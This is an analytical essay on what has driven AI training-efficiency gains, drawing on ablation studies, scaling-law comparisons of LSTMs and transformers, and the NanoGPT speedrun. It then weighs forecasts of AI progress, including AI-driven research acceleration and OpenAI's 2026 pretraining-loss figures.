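| Agents valued by the survey | 167 | 1.1 times as high |
| Agents valued by running time | 670 | 0.3 times as high |

We would expect a new paradigm to bring a recovery in research productivity. But estimates based on headcount would show a recovery even if everyone was still refining the same methods, because the work of AI agents would count as output but not as input. Estimates that cover 2026 will therefore be biased towards the succession hypothesis unless they count agents as an input.

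*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) proposes a way to include AI agents in estimates of research effort. It models effective AI labour as C^γ K, where C is the capability of the agents, K is the computing power that runs them, and γ is the value of better agents relative to more of them. A 1 per cent rise in capability then raises research effort by γs per cent, where s is the fraction of research spending that goes on running agents. If γ were 2 and s were 0.1, effort would rise by 0.2 per cent. The paper calls on laboratories to publish detailed figures for this spending.

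A single value for capability may be too simple, though. Udinmwen reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 per cent of tasks that involved writing inference code. Making effort depend on AI capability also worsens the statistical problem, because the input then depends partly on the output and the two will rise together.

Agents may also be changing what kind of research gets done. According to OpenAI's September report, high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of what its agents wrote, while coding, technical help and monitoring training runs all grew. Most of that work looks like exploitation, although people use the same tools for exploratory research. Agents may also be starting to contribute ideas. OpenAI's staff credited humans with the ideas they were asked about from GPT-6 Astra, but said the company's Codex agent had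 helped produce key insights for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

### Looking for a break in 2012 or 2017

None of these estimates isolates a paradigm change. Besiroglu and colleagues' data begin with AlexNet, so they contain no earlier period for comparison. The data include both convolutional networks and transformers, but the analysis assumes that computing power and human input have the same effects on both. Erdil and colleagues' vision estimate gives one growth rate for the decade after 2012, so it cannot distinguish a sudden jump from steady progress.

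Douglas and Verstyuk's long series comes closest to showing a break. Patents doubled about every ten years over the whole period, but since 2012 they have grown about as fast as the benchmark measures. However, Douglas and Verstyuk suspect that they underestimated the growth of computing power for AI, because they assumed that AI research always used the same share of national computing power. The revenue of Nvidia, whose chips most AI developers use, was equivalent to 3 per cent of American investment in computers in 2010 and 18 per cent in 2022. Other researchers have found that the computing power used to train milestone models doubled about every six months over those years. In Douglas and Verstyuk's formula, that growth alone would double output every two and a half years, roughly the pace of the benchmarks, which would leave no break in productivity to explain.

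That would not rule out a new paradigm in 2012, however. Deep learning gained more from extra computing power than earlier methods did, so it may have raised the weight on computing power rather than the overall level of productivity. Douglas and Verstyuk hold that weight at 0.2 throughout. Besiroglu and colleagues found higher weights, which is consistent with such a change, but they compared deep learning with other sciences, not with earlier machine learning. Fitting their model to vision research from the decade before AlexNet would test this directly, if anyone could recover how much computing power those researchers used.

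A jump in benchmark scores would be weak evidence of a new paradigm by itself. Epoch AI's *Power Laws in Speedrunning and Machine Learning* fitted a statistical model to successive records and found that about one improvement in fifty is more than ten times as large as other recent ones. At that rate, we would expect about ten such jumps in 500 records as part of the ordinary pattern.

The transformer would be especially hard to detect. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* notes that the transformer's advantage is large in big training runs and relatively small in little ones. Efficiency measured on the small models most researchers could afford in 2017 would have shown only a modest gain. Most of the benefit came over the following years as laboratories trained larger models, and an estimate that counts computing power as an input could easily attribute that benefit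 to the computing power.

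## Which innovations made training more efficient

Researchers can use experiments called ablations to separate the effect of a new method from that of extra computing power. They replace one innovation in a modern model with its predecessor, retrain the model, and measure how much more computing power it needs to perform as well as before. Ablations test the exploitation and succession hypotheses more directly than citations or research productivity can, because they link each gain to a named method, and we can ask whether that method replaced an earlier approach or refined it.

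These experiments measure algorithmic progress, the fall in the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance due to better methods. If an old method needs 600 hours on a chip to reach the same performance that a new one reaches in 200, the new method is three times as efficient. For language models, performance usually means loss, a score for how badly a model predicts the next piece of text.

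### Estimates from published models

Early estimates compared existing models without retraining them. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) fitted data on 231 models from 2012 to 2023 with an equation in which methods improve at a constant rate. It found that the computing power needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months. The published version gives a 90 per cent interval of 2 to 22 months, so the pace was very uncertain.

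Extending the trend from 2014 to 2023 implies a 22,000-fold gain in training efficiency, which became the standard figure. Ho and colleagues called this extrapolation naive because they had not observed a gain that large in their data. They estimated that the transformer contributed a 7.2-fold gain (range 3.3 to 45.7), about a fifth of the total on a logarithmic scale. By this estimate, the transformer equalled nearly two years of ordinary progress, and most of the total gain came from other improvements.

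The equation assumes that every laboratory has equally good methods in any given year. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho reports Parker Whitfill's objection that, because of this assumption, the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower than estimated. Ho calls the objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". The equation also assumes that a better method saves the same proportion of computing power in small and large models, which Ho and colleagues had warned might be false.

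### Removing one innovation at a time

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to trace the 22,000-fold gain to particular innovations. They trained a small transformer with 3.6 million parameters (adjustable weights), swapped individual components for alternatives, and compared the computing power needed to reach a loss of 5.3. For every version, they retuned the learning rate, which sets how far each training step changes the weights.

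| Newer component | Older component | Efficiency gain |
|---|---|---|
| Normalising signals before each layer's main calculation | Normalising them afterwards | 1.87 |
| AdamW, a version of the Adam training algorithm | Plain gradient descent | 1.67 |
| Rotary encoding of word positions | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU activation function | GeLU | 1.17 |
| RMSNorm, a simpler kind of normalisation | Layer normalisation | 1.09 |
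| Current learning-rate schedules | Earlier schedules | Under 1.05 |

Multiplying such gains together overstates the total. Gundlach and colleagues reversed the changes to normalisation, position encoding, activation function and schedule together in one model. Efficiency fell 1.33-fold, while the results of reversing each change individually had predicted a 3.55-fold loss. They compare reversing a single change to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it would run worse than it did in a Model T.

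Suppose two components work only in combination, and together they double a model's efficiency. Removing either one loses the whole gain, so ablating each separately suggests that each contributes a factor of two. Multiplying these factors gives an estimated fourfold gain, twice the actual gain.

The size of the shortfall is less certain than these figures suggest, because the 1.33 comes from curves fitted to models of many sizes, while individual training runs give 2.7. By either figure, several years of well-known refinements to the transformer saved less than two thirds of the computing power at this scale.

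Poor comparisons can also inflate reported gains. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) retested ten alternatives to AdamW, several of which had been reported to double training speed. Adjusting only the learning rate in a widely used AdamW recipe made training up to twice as fast. No alternative was more than 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW.

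### Gains that grow with scale

The small ablations accounted for far less than a 22,000-fold gain. Even the modern transformer was only 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM recurrent network. Allowing for better data, better ways of splitting text and one further change to the architecture brought the total gain to about 76-fold.

Gundlach and colleagues therefore trained LSTMs and transformers of many sizes, from about 1.6 million parameters to 20.5 million for LSTMs and 29 million for transformers. For each design, they fitted the best loss (L) to the number of arithmetic operations used in training (C):

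L = 1.9 + A × C^(−a)

The 1.9 is the loss that would remain no matter how much computing power was used, because text is partly unpredictable. The exponent a determines how quickly the rest of the loss falls as computing power increases.

| Design | A | a |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 39.7 | 0.067 |
| 2017-style transformer | 74.9 | 0.089 |
| Modern transformer | 86.2 | 0.093 |

The transformer's advantage depends on the budget because its exponent is larger. To calculate the advantage, we set the reducible loss of an LSTM with budget C_L equal to that of a 2017-style transformer with budget C_T:

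39.7 × C_L^(−0.067) = 74.9 × C_T^(−0.089)

Solving for the ratio of the budgets gives

C_L / C_T ≈ 0.000077 × C_T^0.328

| Transformer's budget (operations) | Reducible loss | LSTM's budget for the same loss | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^15 | 3.46 | 6.5 × 10^15 | 6.5 |
| 10^19 | 1.53 | 1.3 × 10^21 | About 130 |
| 10^22 | 0.83 | 1.3 × 10^25 | About 1,300 |

Each tenfold increase in computing power roughly doubles the transformer's efficiency gain, which makes the transformer a scale-dependent innovation. If the exponents were equal, C_T would cancel out of the ratio and the gain would be the same at every scale.

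The curves for the 2017-style and modern transformers are nearly parallel, so Gundlach and colleagues treat the efficiency gain from the refinements between them as independent of scale. Taken literally, the small difference in slope (0.089 versus 0.093) would mean a gain of about twofold at 10^22 operations, still far smaller than the gain from replacing the LSTM.

### From Kaplan to Chinchilla

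The other scale-dependent change was a better way of dividing computing power between the size of a model and the amount of text it learns from. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most of any increase into size. Hoffmann and colleagues corrected this in 2022, in the paper that introduced the Chinchilla model. In the formulas that Gundlach and colleagues use, ten times as much computing power makes the model 5.4 times as large under Kaplan's rule but provides only 1.9 times as much text, compared with 2.8 times and 3.5 times under the Chinchilla rule.

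Gundlach and colleagues calculated this gain from Hoffmann's formula for loss instead of training new models. By their equation, the gain from switching rules grows with the training budget. It is small at 10^20 operations, reaches 3.7-fold at 1.3 × 10^22, their figure for the largest training budgets of 2023, and would be about 18-fold at 10^24.

At the 2023 budget, the full account is as follows. Because the gains multiply, the shares use logarithms.

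| Change | Efficiency gain | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Kaplan to Chinchilla | 3.7 | 16% |
| Everything independent of scale | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | About 3,360 | 100% |

The split between the top two rows is somewhat artificial. The LSTMs in the experiments already had plenty of text for their size. One row measures the gain from replacing them with a transformer trained by Kaplan's inferior rule, and the other measures the gain from correcting that rule with Chinchilla's. Comparing the LSTM directly with a well-balanced 2017-style transformer gives a 1,309-fold gain, or 88 per cent of the total. Chinchilla corrected a real error, but the correction helped only people who had followed Kaplan's advice.

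### How far to trust the extrapolation

The total of 3,360 depends on extending curves far beyond the experiments. Epoch AI points out that the LSTM runs used fewer than 10^17 operations, so the 2023 budget is more than 100,000 times larger. When Gundlach and colleagues made the gap between the LSTM and transformer exponents 25 per cent smaller or larger, holding the measured loss at 10^16 operations fixed, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. Replacing the LSTM and correcting Kaplan's rule still accounted for most of the total.

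The comparison could also be unfair to either design. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers and little time on LSTMs, so better settings for LSTMs might narrow the gap. But the models processed only 128 tokens at a time, and transformers may gain more than LSTMs from longer passages. Either error could grow with scale, which small experiments would not reveal.

Gundlach and colleagues may also have missed a scale-dependent innovation, the mixture-of-experts model, which contains many sub-networks and uses only a few of them for each piece of text. Based on earlier studies, they credit this design with a constant twofold gain. *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025) instead predicts a gain of more than sevenfold at 10^22 operations. In its test, a mixture-of-experts model with 17.5 billion parameters, of which 0.85 billion were active at a time, slightly outperformed a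 conventional model with 6.1 billion parameters trained on the same text.

Using seven instead of two would raise the total to nearly 12,000, about half the older estimate of 22,000. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites this result and a still larger estimate as signs that Gundlach and colleagues understate scale-dependence. The result would also mean that a major gain came from changing the transformer without replacing it.

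### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, provides a much more detailed record of small improvements. Competitors try to train a 124-million-parameter language model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. METR (2026) examined 77 records that 36 people set between May 2024 and March 2026. Training time fell from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speed-up, so each record was on average less than 5 per cent faster than the one before.

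A METR researcher used Claude Code to classify each record by how obvious its idea was. Shallow changes, such as upgrading a software library, and moderate ones, which needed some expertise, together made training about 21 times faster. Deep ideas and breakthroughs multiplied that by only about 1.5, for a total speed-up of 31 times.

METR also classified where the ideas came from.

| Source of the idea | Example | Combined speed-up |
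|---|---|---|
| Imported from existing work | A faster software library for attention | 6.7 |
| Adapted with significant changes | Shortcuts between layers, taken from a network called U-net | 3.0 |
| Invented during the contest | Muon, a method for updating weights | 1.6 |

Much of the early progress was catching up with published research. Only one of the first 20 records relied on an invention, compared with a third of the later ones. Contestants therefore kept coming up with new ideas, but these made less difference than the published ones.

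METR called Muon a breakthrough because developers widely adopted it, including for the large models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, but a breakthrough in this sense need not be a large gain. Wen and colleagues found that methods of Muon's type were 1.4 times as fast as AdamW for models with 0.1 billion parameters but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. If that trend continues, Muon's advantage will keep shrinking with scale, unlike the transformer's, which grows.

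METR cautions that the record leaves out failed attempts and that methods that work in a small model may not help a large one. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, found similar gains in models with 124 million and 1.5 billion parameters, though slightly larger in the smaller model. He suspects that some records depend on tricks that work only at a particular size. He estimates that efficiency on this kind of task improved about 1.6-fold a year between 2019 and 2026, well below the 2.8-fold a year implied by an eight-month halving time.

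### A few large changes or many small ones

The speedrun results point to many small changes and the scaling experiments to one large one, but these findings do not contradict each other. The speedrun began seven years after the transformer appeared, none of its records replaced the transformer, and its models stayed the same size. Its results therefore illustrate progress from exploiting an existing architecture, but they could hardly have revealed another change of architecture or a gain that appears only in much larger models.

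At the level of architecture, the experiments support one change of paradigm followed by exploitation of the new one. If most of the gain between 2012 and 2023 came from replacing the LSTM with the transformer, the new paradigm mattered more than the refinements before and after it. But the succession hypothesis predicts a series of such replacements, not just one. Chinchilla doesn't count as a second replacement, because it was a better way to train the same architecture.

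Even the transformer's share is ambiguous, because much of its gain came after its invention. In the worked example, its advantage grows from 130-fold to 1,300-fold as the budget rises from 10^19 to 10^22 operations, although the method stays the same. Measured progress therefore depends on the baseline, and a large gain over an obsolete method is poor evidence of continuing invention. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts models, which improve by 63 per cent a year relative to LSTMs but not at all relative to ordinary transformers.

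Better data may explain more of the recent progress than either kind of change to the model. Beren Millidge argued this in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), and Patel and Han tested it in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2026). They combined model recipes from 2019 to 2025 with training text from the same years and scored the resulting models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10^19 operations, newer text gave a 12-fold gain and newer recipes a 3.7-fold gain.

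Multiplying these gains together gives a 44-fold improvement, but Patel and Han report a joint improvement of 1.57-fold a year for six years, or about 15-fold. They caution that careful filtering may matter less for large models, because they have room to learn from both good and poor text. Still, the result fits a period of exploiting an existing paradigm, since every recipe they tested was a transformer and most of the newer datasets were more carefully selected versions of the same web pages.

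### What the experiments leave out

All of these experiments concern pretraining, so they don't cover reinforcement learning for reasoning, the strongest candidate for a new paradigm in training methods since 2023. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the change to reasoning models was worth about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining. They also note that some methods, such as training a model to follow instructions, make it more useful without lowering its loss. An account based on loss leaves out these gains.

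Unpublished methods are another gap in the evidence. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Byrnes, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as saying that leading companies regularly find improvements of about 1.2-fold, sometimes twofold and occasionally tenfold. If these gains multiplied fully, about 13 of the 1.2-fold improvements would equal one tenfold improvement. Counting many small unpublished improvements could therefore raise the share of progress attributed to small changes.

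Byrnes doubts that these improvements add up to as much as Amodei suggests, because some may only offset new problems. If a company buys more chips and its utilisation falls from 60 to 40 per cent, engineers who restore it to 60 have made a 1.5-fold improvement, but the company is only as efficient as it was before the purchase. The suspicion is reasonable, though outsiders can't check how often this happens.

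Counting operations also ignores how well each design uses hardware. An LSTM processes one word at a time, so it wastes the ability of graphics processors to do many calculations at once, whereas a transformer can process a whole passage together during training. The count therefore probably understates how much the transformer helped in practice. Patel and Han similarly argue that better model designs were valuable mainly because they made much larger amounts of computing power usable.

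There is no neutral way to divide the credit between an architecture and the computing power that made it worthwhile, because the split depends on which is changed first. In the worked example, moving from an LSTM with 10^15 operations to a 2017-style transformer with 10^22 is equivalent to giving the LSTM 13 billion times as much computing power. If the laboratory changes the architecture first, the transformer contributes a factor of 6.5 and the added computing power a factor of 2 billion. If it adds the computing power first, that contributes a factor of 10 million and the transformer a factor of 1,300.

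## What the measures imply for forecasting AI

Forecasters need to know whether the gains will continue, but they don't need to settle how much credit an architecture deserves. People who agree that AI has mostly exploited one paradigm still draw opposite conclusions about AI's future. Some expect progress to slow because paradigms run out. Others expect new paradigms to keep arriving, or think the current one is good enough to automate the search for the next.

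### Whether the current paradigm will run out

The argument for a slowdown has three premises:

- AI's recent progress comes from exploiting one paradigm.
- Every paradigm offers a limited supply of improvements, and researchers tend to make the easy ones first.
- Exploiting this paradigm will not produce a successor in time.
- Therefore, progress will slow.

Lu and colleagues defend the third premise by arguing that a winning approach uses up the ideas its successor needs. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including the deep-learning pioneer Yann LeCun, think the field is aiming at the wrong target. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, they recommend a turn to self-supervised learning, in which a system learns by predicting hidden parts of its data, and to world models, which predict the consequences of actions. They cite a theorem that no single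 algorithm works best on every problem. That is a reason to expect specialised systems to beat general ones with the same resources, but not evidence that current methods have stopped improving. Language-model pretraining is also a kind of self-supervised learning, so the field could follow this advice and keep much of its current paradigm.

The second premise is probably true, but it gives no date. The symbolic era lasted 32 years, and deep learning is in its fourteenth year. If research effort keeps growing, as it did in the chip industry, progress can also stay fast long after improvements become harder to find.

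A slowdown would therefore be more likely if effort stopped growing. Staff numbers at leading laboratories have been growing about 2.3-fold a year. At that rate, a laboratory with 5,000 employees would need more than 300,000 in five years. If staff numbers grew by 20 per cent a year instead, and r (the returns to research) were about 1.1, efficiency would eventually grow only about 1.2-fold a year instead of 2.5-fold, unless AI systems supplied the missing effort.

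Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) made a testable forecast of a slowdown in AI progress. In February 2026, they fitted an S-shaped curve to METR's data on the length of tasks that AI systems can complete and found that the curve had already passed its inflection point, after which growth slows. They also proposed a model in which base and reasoning abilities improve at separate rates, which predicts an inflection in the near future.

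The forecast has done badly so far. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR found in November that some capabilities were still growing exponentially. The base models also began to improve faster in 2026. This is not very surprising, because an S-curve looks almost exponential until it nears its ceiling. In the standard version, a technology at 1 per cent of its ceiling still grows at 99 per cent of its initial rate, and one at 10 per cent grows at 90 per cent. It is therefore hard to estimate the ceiling from noisy early data.

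Lu and colleagues note that claims of imminent stagnation followed all three of the breakthroughs they count, and the first two sets of claims were wrong. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR's investigators observed no strong diminishing returns at Anthropic during their *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Their observation is useful evidence about the next year or so, but much weaker evidence about the next ten.

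### Whether new paradigms will keep arriving

Optimists about the long trend can accept that each paradigm runs out:

- Since 2012, AI has had a major breakthrough about every five years.
- Each one arrived before progress under the last had stalled.
- The conditions that produced them still hold.
- Therefore, the long-run trend will continue.

We can turn the first premise into a probability. If breakthroughs arrive at random at an average rate of μ a year, the chance of at least one in t years is

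P = 1 − e^(−μt)

Lu and colleagues count three breakthroughs in 14 years (AlexNet, the transformer and large language models), so μ is 3/14, or about 0.21 a year. The chance of at least one more in the next five years is then 1 − e^(−1.07), or 66 per cent.

However, three events are too few to estimate the rate precisely. The 95 per cent interval for μ runs from 0.044 to 0.63 a year, which puts the chance of at least one event in five years between 20 and 96 per cent. The estimate also depends on the level at which one counts events.

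| What counts as a breakthrough | Count | Chance of at least one in five years | Range from the 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, the transformer and large language models | 3 in 14 years | 66% | 20% to 96% |
| Those three and reinforcement learning for reasoning | 4 in 14 years | 76% | 32% to 97% |
| The transformer and large language models, with the clock starting at AlexNet | 2 in 14 years | 51% | 8% to 92% |
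| A new main architecture for language | 1 in 14 years | 30% | 1% to 86% |
| A new dominant approach for the whole field, since 1955 | 2 in 71 years | 13% | 2% to 40% |

The third row corrects a bias in the first. The 14 years begin in 2012 because AlexNet appeared then, so the period was certain to contain at least one breakthrough. Leaving AlexNet out of the count lowers the estimate to about even odds.

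With so few events, nobody can check whether the rate is constant either. Running out of ideas would lower it, and growing research effort would raise it. New evidence should move the estimate slowly, so a few years without a breakthrough would not justify certainty that progress has stagnated. Five more years without one would make the record three breakthroughs in 19 years and lower the chance of one in the following five years from 66 to 55 per cent. Another breakthrough tomorrow would raise the current 66 per cent to 76.

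Even if a new paradigm arrives, progress may not stay on its previous trend. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the highest score has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. If reasoning was a new paradigm in training methods, it more than doubled the pace. A forecaster who expected a new method but extended the old trend would have badly underestimated capabilities.

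Epoch AI looked for acceleration in four measures of capability and found it in three, at about the time reasoning models arrived. The fourth measure comes from WeirdML V2, a test that gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no external tools. Epoch AI suggests that progress there may have stayed steady because recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such conditions. It also notes that developers began using more computing power at inference and more reinforcement learning within the same few months, so it is hard to attribute the acceleration to one change.

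Judging by the base rate, another breakthrough of the kind Lu and colleagues count is somewhat more likely than not by 2031. This does not mean that progress will keep its present pace, which also depends on how large the breakthrough is and how soon developers can use it.

### Whether AI can find the next paradigm

A third group thinks that the current paradigm may be sufficient even if it is running out. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, writes that AI's varied methods are mostly ways of harnessing the intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a model to predict a very large body of data. If that process can produce a good AI researcher, people may not need to find its successor themselves. The argument goes:

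- AI systems built under the current paradigm will be able to do most AI research, including the search for new paradigms.
- They will increase research effort much faster than hiring can.
- The extra effort will more than offset the growing difficulty of progress.
- Therefore, progress will accelerate.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues for the second premise. Human research effort worldwide grows by less than 5 per cent a year, and the paper estimates that the total cognitive labour of AI systems is growing more than 500 times faster. AI labour adds little to the total while it is small, but once it is comparable to human labour, total research effort should grow at roughly the same rate as AI labour.

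The third premise depends on r. In the idea production function, a technology at level A grows at the rate α S^λ A^(−β), where S is research effort. Suppose that AI systems do all the research and that effort grows in proportion to the technology, so S = cA for some constant c. Substituting gives

growth rate of A = α (cA)^λ A^(−β) = α c^λ A^(λ−β)

Growth speeds up as A rises only if λ is greater than β, so r = λ/β must be greater than 1. If λ is 0.8 and β is 0.5, r is 1.6 and each doubling of the technology makes growth 23 per cent faster. Each doubling then takes less time than the last, and the equation implies infinite progress after about five times the length of the first doubling. Something outside the equation would have to stop the acceleration before then. If λ is still 0.8 but β is 1, r is 0.8 and each doubling makes growth 13 per cent slower. When r is exactly 1, the growth rate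 stays constant.

The condition is stricter if computing power stays fixed. More efficient software would still let a laboratory run more AI researchers on the same chips, but it would not supply more chips for their experiments. If labour has a weight of 0.65 in research effort and computing power 0.35, effort grows only as A^0.65. Acceleration then requires 0.65r to exceed 1, which raises the threshold for r from 1 to about 1.54. Most of the estimates of r for AI software fall between 0.8 and 1.6, on both sides of 1 and mostly below 1.54.

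Estimates of r also rest on an unstated assumption about paradigms. Suppose that research effort doubled every year from 2012 to 2023, a 2,048-fold increase, and that training efficiency improved 3,360-fold, as Gundlach and colleagues estimate. Dividing the logarithm of progress by the logarithm of effort gives an r of 1.07, just high enough for progress to accelerate. But replacing LSTMs with the transformer accounts for a factor of 1,309 in that gain. Without it, the improvement is only 2.6-fold and r is 0.12. Even if the transformer contributed only about a fifth of the total gain on a logarithmic scale, as Ho and colleagues estimated, r would fall to 0.85 without it.

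The lower figures are too pessimistic, because they exclude the transformer's gains but include the effort spent finding and improving it. Without the transformer, some of that effort would have gone into other methods. But forecasting with 1.07 assumes that another 2,048-fold increase in effort would produce another discovery of the same size, based on only one such discovery. It also assumes that training budgets will keep growing, since the transformer's advantage was modest at small scale.

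Finding a new paradigm may be the kind of research that AI systems do worst. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff considered none of them useful. Reinforcement learning is also harder to apply to tasks such as choosing a research direction, where no program can check the answer. A program can check whether a new architecture lowers the loss, so thousands of agents could try thousands of designs. But small experiments would have undervalued the transformer, and few laboratories could afford thousands of large experiments.

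The best recent evidence about the whole feedback loop is METR's estimate that progress on clearly defined tasks at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4-fold with other laboratories' models included. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

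An earlier calculation makes that share look high. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd considered similar signs in spring 2026. He cited an estimate that AI made researchers about 1.6 times as productive, and reckoned that this would make overall progress only about 1.2 times as fast, because research also needs computing power. If the same relationship held at higher levels, researchers would have to be about six times as productive for progress to double in speed. Either AI systems had become far more useful by October, or progress depends more on labour than Todd assumed, or something else contributed.

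*nostalgebraist's Shortform* suggests that Anthropic's recent speed-up may be the same gain from reinforcement learning that OpenAI had a year earlier. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did the same only in late 2025. Each company had a single speed-up of similar size. If this explanation is right, METR measured the spread of one training paradigm, not the start of a feedback loop. The explanation is simple and fits the public data well, although METR saw evidence that isn't public.

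Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates the feedback loop into three stages, which clarifies what the doubling supports: better models supply more research labour, more labour adds to total research effort, and more effort produces better models. He now thinks the first stage is much stronger than he did before, the second slightly stronger and the third a bit stronger. He is cautious about the second stage because researchers may need ever larger training runs to find or benefit from the next scale-dependent method. He concludes that accelerating progress has become more likely but "could still go either way".

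Forecasts from this argument vary widely. In February, a model in METR's *Notes* predicted that AI would automate 99 per cent of AI research and development in about 2032. In November, Cotra calculated that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration at Anthropic compounds. The forecasts differ largely because they assume different strengths of feedback, and one year of data from one company is not enough to determine the actual strength.

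### Scores that arrive too late

Citation measures would be of limited use to forecasters even if they worked perfectly. CD5 needs five years of citations, so a score for the 2017 transformer paper could not have been complete until 2022, when ChatGPT appeared. A reasoning-model paper published in late 2024 will have a full score in late 2029, and one published today will have a full score in late 2031. If breakthroughs come about every five years, the score for one will arrive at roughly the same time as the next.

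Measures based on vocabulary are faster, but Lu and colleagues' method still needs two years of papers to detect a new idea and at least three to detect that an old one has died out. They concede that neither bibliometric signals nor peer reviews reliably identify the research that will start the next cycle.

Secrecy is a bigger problem, because citation measures can only score published papers. If a laboratory found a successor to the transformer and kept it secret, the disruption index would miss it and might later credit whoever first published something similar. METR says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence it found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

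### The acceleration of 2026

In November 2026, OpenAI released figures that it had previously kept private. Pachocki's post gave the log-perplexity, also called pretraining loss, of the company's base models, which are its models before reinforcement learning. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains how this is calculated. The model is run on a text it has not seen, and it gives a probability to each token (a word or part of one) that actually comes next. Log-perplexity is the average of the negative natural logarithms of those probabilities.

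虎嗅网's *OpenAI首席科学家称深度学习研究或于2027年前后出现「雪崩式」加速* (2026) reports scores of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that produced groundbreaking results on open problems in mathematics. A score of 0.99 corresponds to a typical probability of 37 per cent for the correct token, and 0.76 to 47 per cent.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to the scores of 13 models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after a break in February 2026, 7.1 times as fast. On the fitted lines, loss fell more in the nine months to November than in the previous three years.

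None of the measures in earlier sections predicted this. No complete CD5 scores exist for papers published after 2021. The count of active ideas in computer science had begun to fall, which would have suggested the opposite. The estimates of r come from equations in which the returns to research stay constant, so a forecaster could not have used them to predict a break in a particular year. Todd did notice an acceleration in spring, but he relied on new models' test results, revenue and the price of computing power. He thought the most likely explanation was a fluke or one unusually large training run.

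Capability tests did not show the same break either. The record on Epoch AI's index rose from 155 in December 2025 to 162 in June 2026, which is about 15 points a year and close to its existing trend. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes METR's tentative explanation, published on 5 December, that models differ in how well they use extra output tokens. A model that predicts text better may not gain as much from reasoning at length before it answers.

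In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), Mowshowitz observes that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. Over that period, the models' scores on Epoch AI's index rose from 126 to 153. Most of that progress must have come from training after pretraining and from reasoning. Ivanov finds something similar for open-weight models in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*. Among models with the same loss, capabilities improved about half as fast as they did among the best open-weight models, with a range of 35 to 75 per cent. Loss seems to track only part of what makes a model capable, and a forecaster who took flat loss as a sign of stagnation would have missed most of the progress since 2023.

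The size of the break is uncertain. Mowshowitz reports a concern that the scores may not correct for the new tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) that OpenAI introduced with GPT-4o. If the new tokenizer splits the same code into 5 per cent fewer tokens, each token is harder to predict, and a model as good as GPT-4 would score 0.96 instead of 0.91. That would hide more than a third of the progress before 2026, and correcting for it would reduce the ratio from seven to about four. Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artifact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits its test set is small.

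The cause is unknown, though there are several possible explanations. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research with computing power to spare. If so, the plateau and the sudden fall would be parts of one slower trend. From GPT-4 to the model that scored 0.76, loss fell by about 0.04 a year, roughly a quarter of the rate since February. This explanation requires neither research help from AI nor a new paradigm, and it is probably the best starting assumption.

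A change in training data could also have contributed. OpenAI measured loss on its own code, and Raschka cites the amount of code in the training mix as an example of the unglamorous work behind pretraining gains. Adding more code would lower this loss without any new method. AI agents may also have helped, since they seem to have contributed ideas to GPT-6.2 Astra. Raschka wants to see the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis, which would show how much of the fall in loss came from larger training runs.

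Data from other companies may help explain a bend in a loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve on 4 December and remarked that laboratories rarely share such data. If several laboratories' curves bend at the same time, a shared cause such as better AI assistance becomes more likely. A bend at OpenAI alone would favour gw's explanation.

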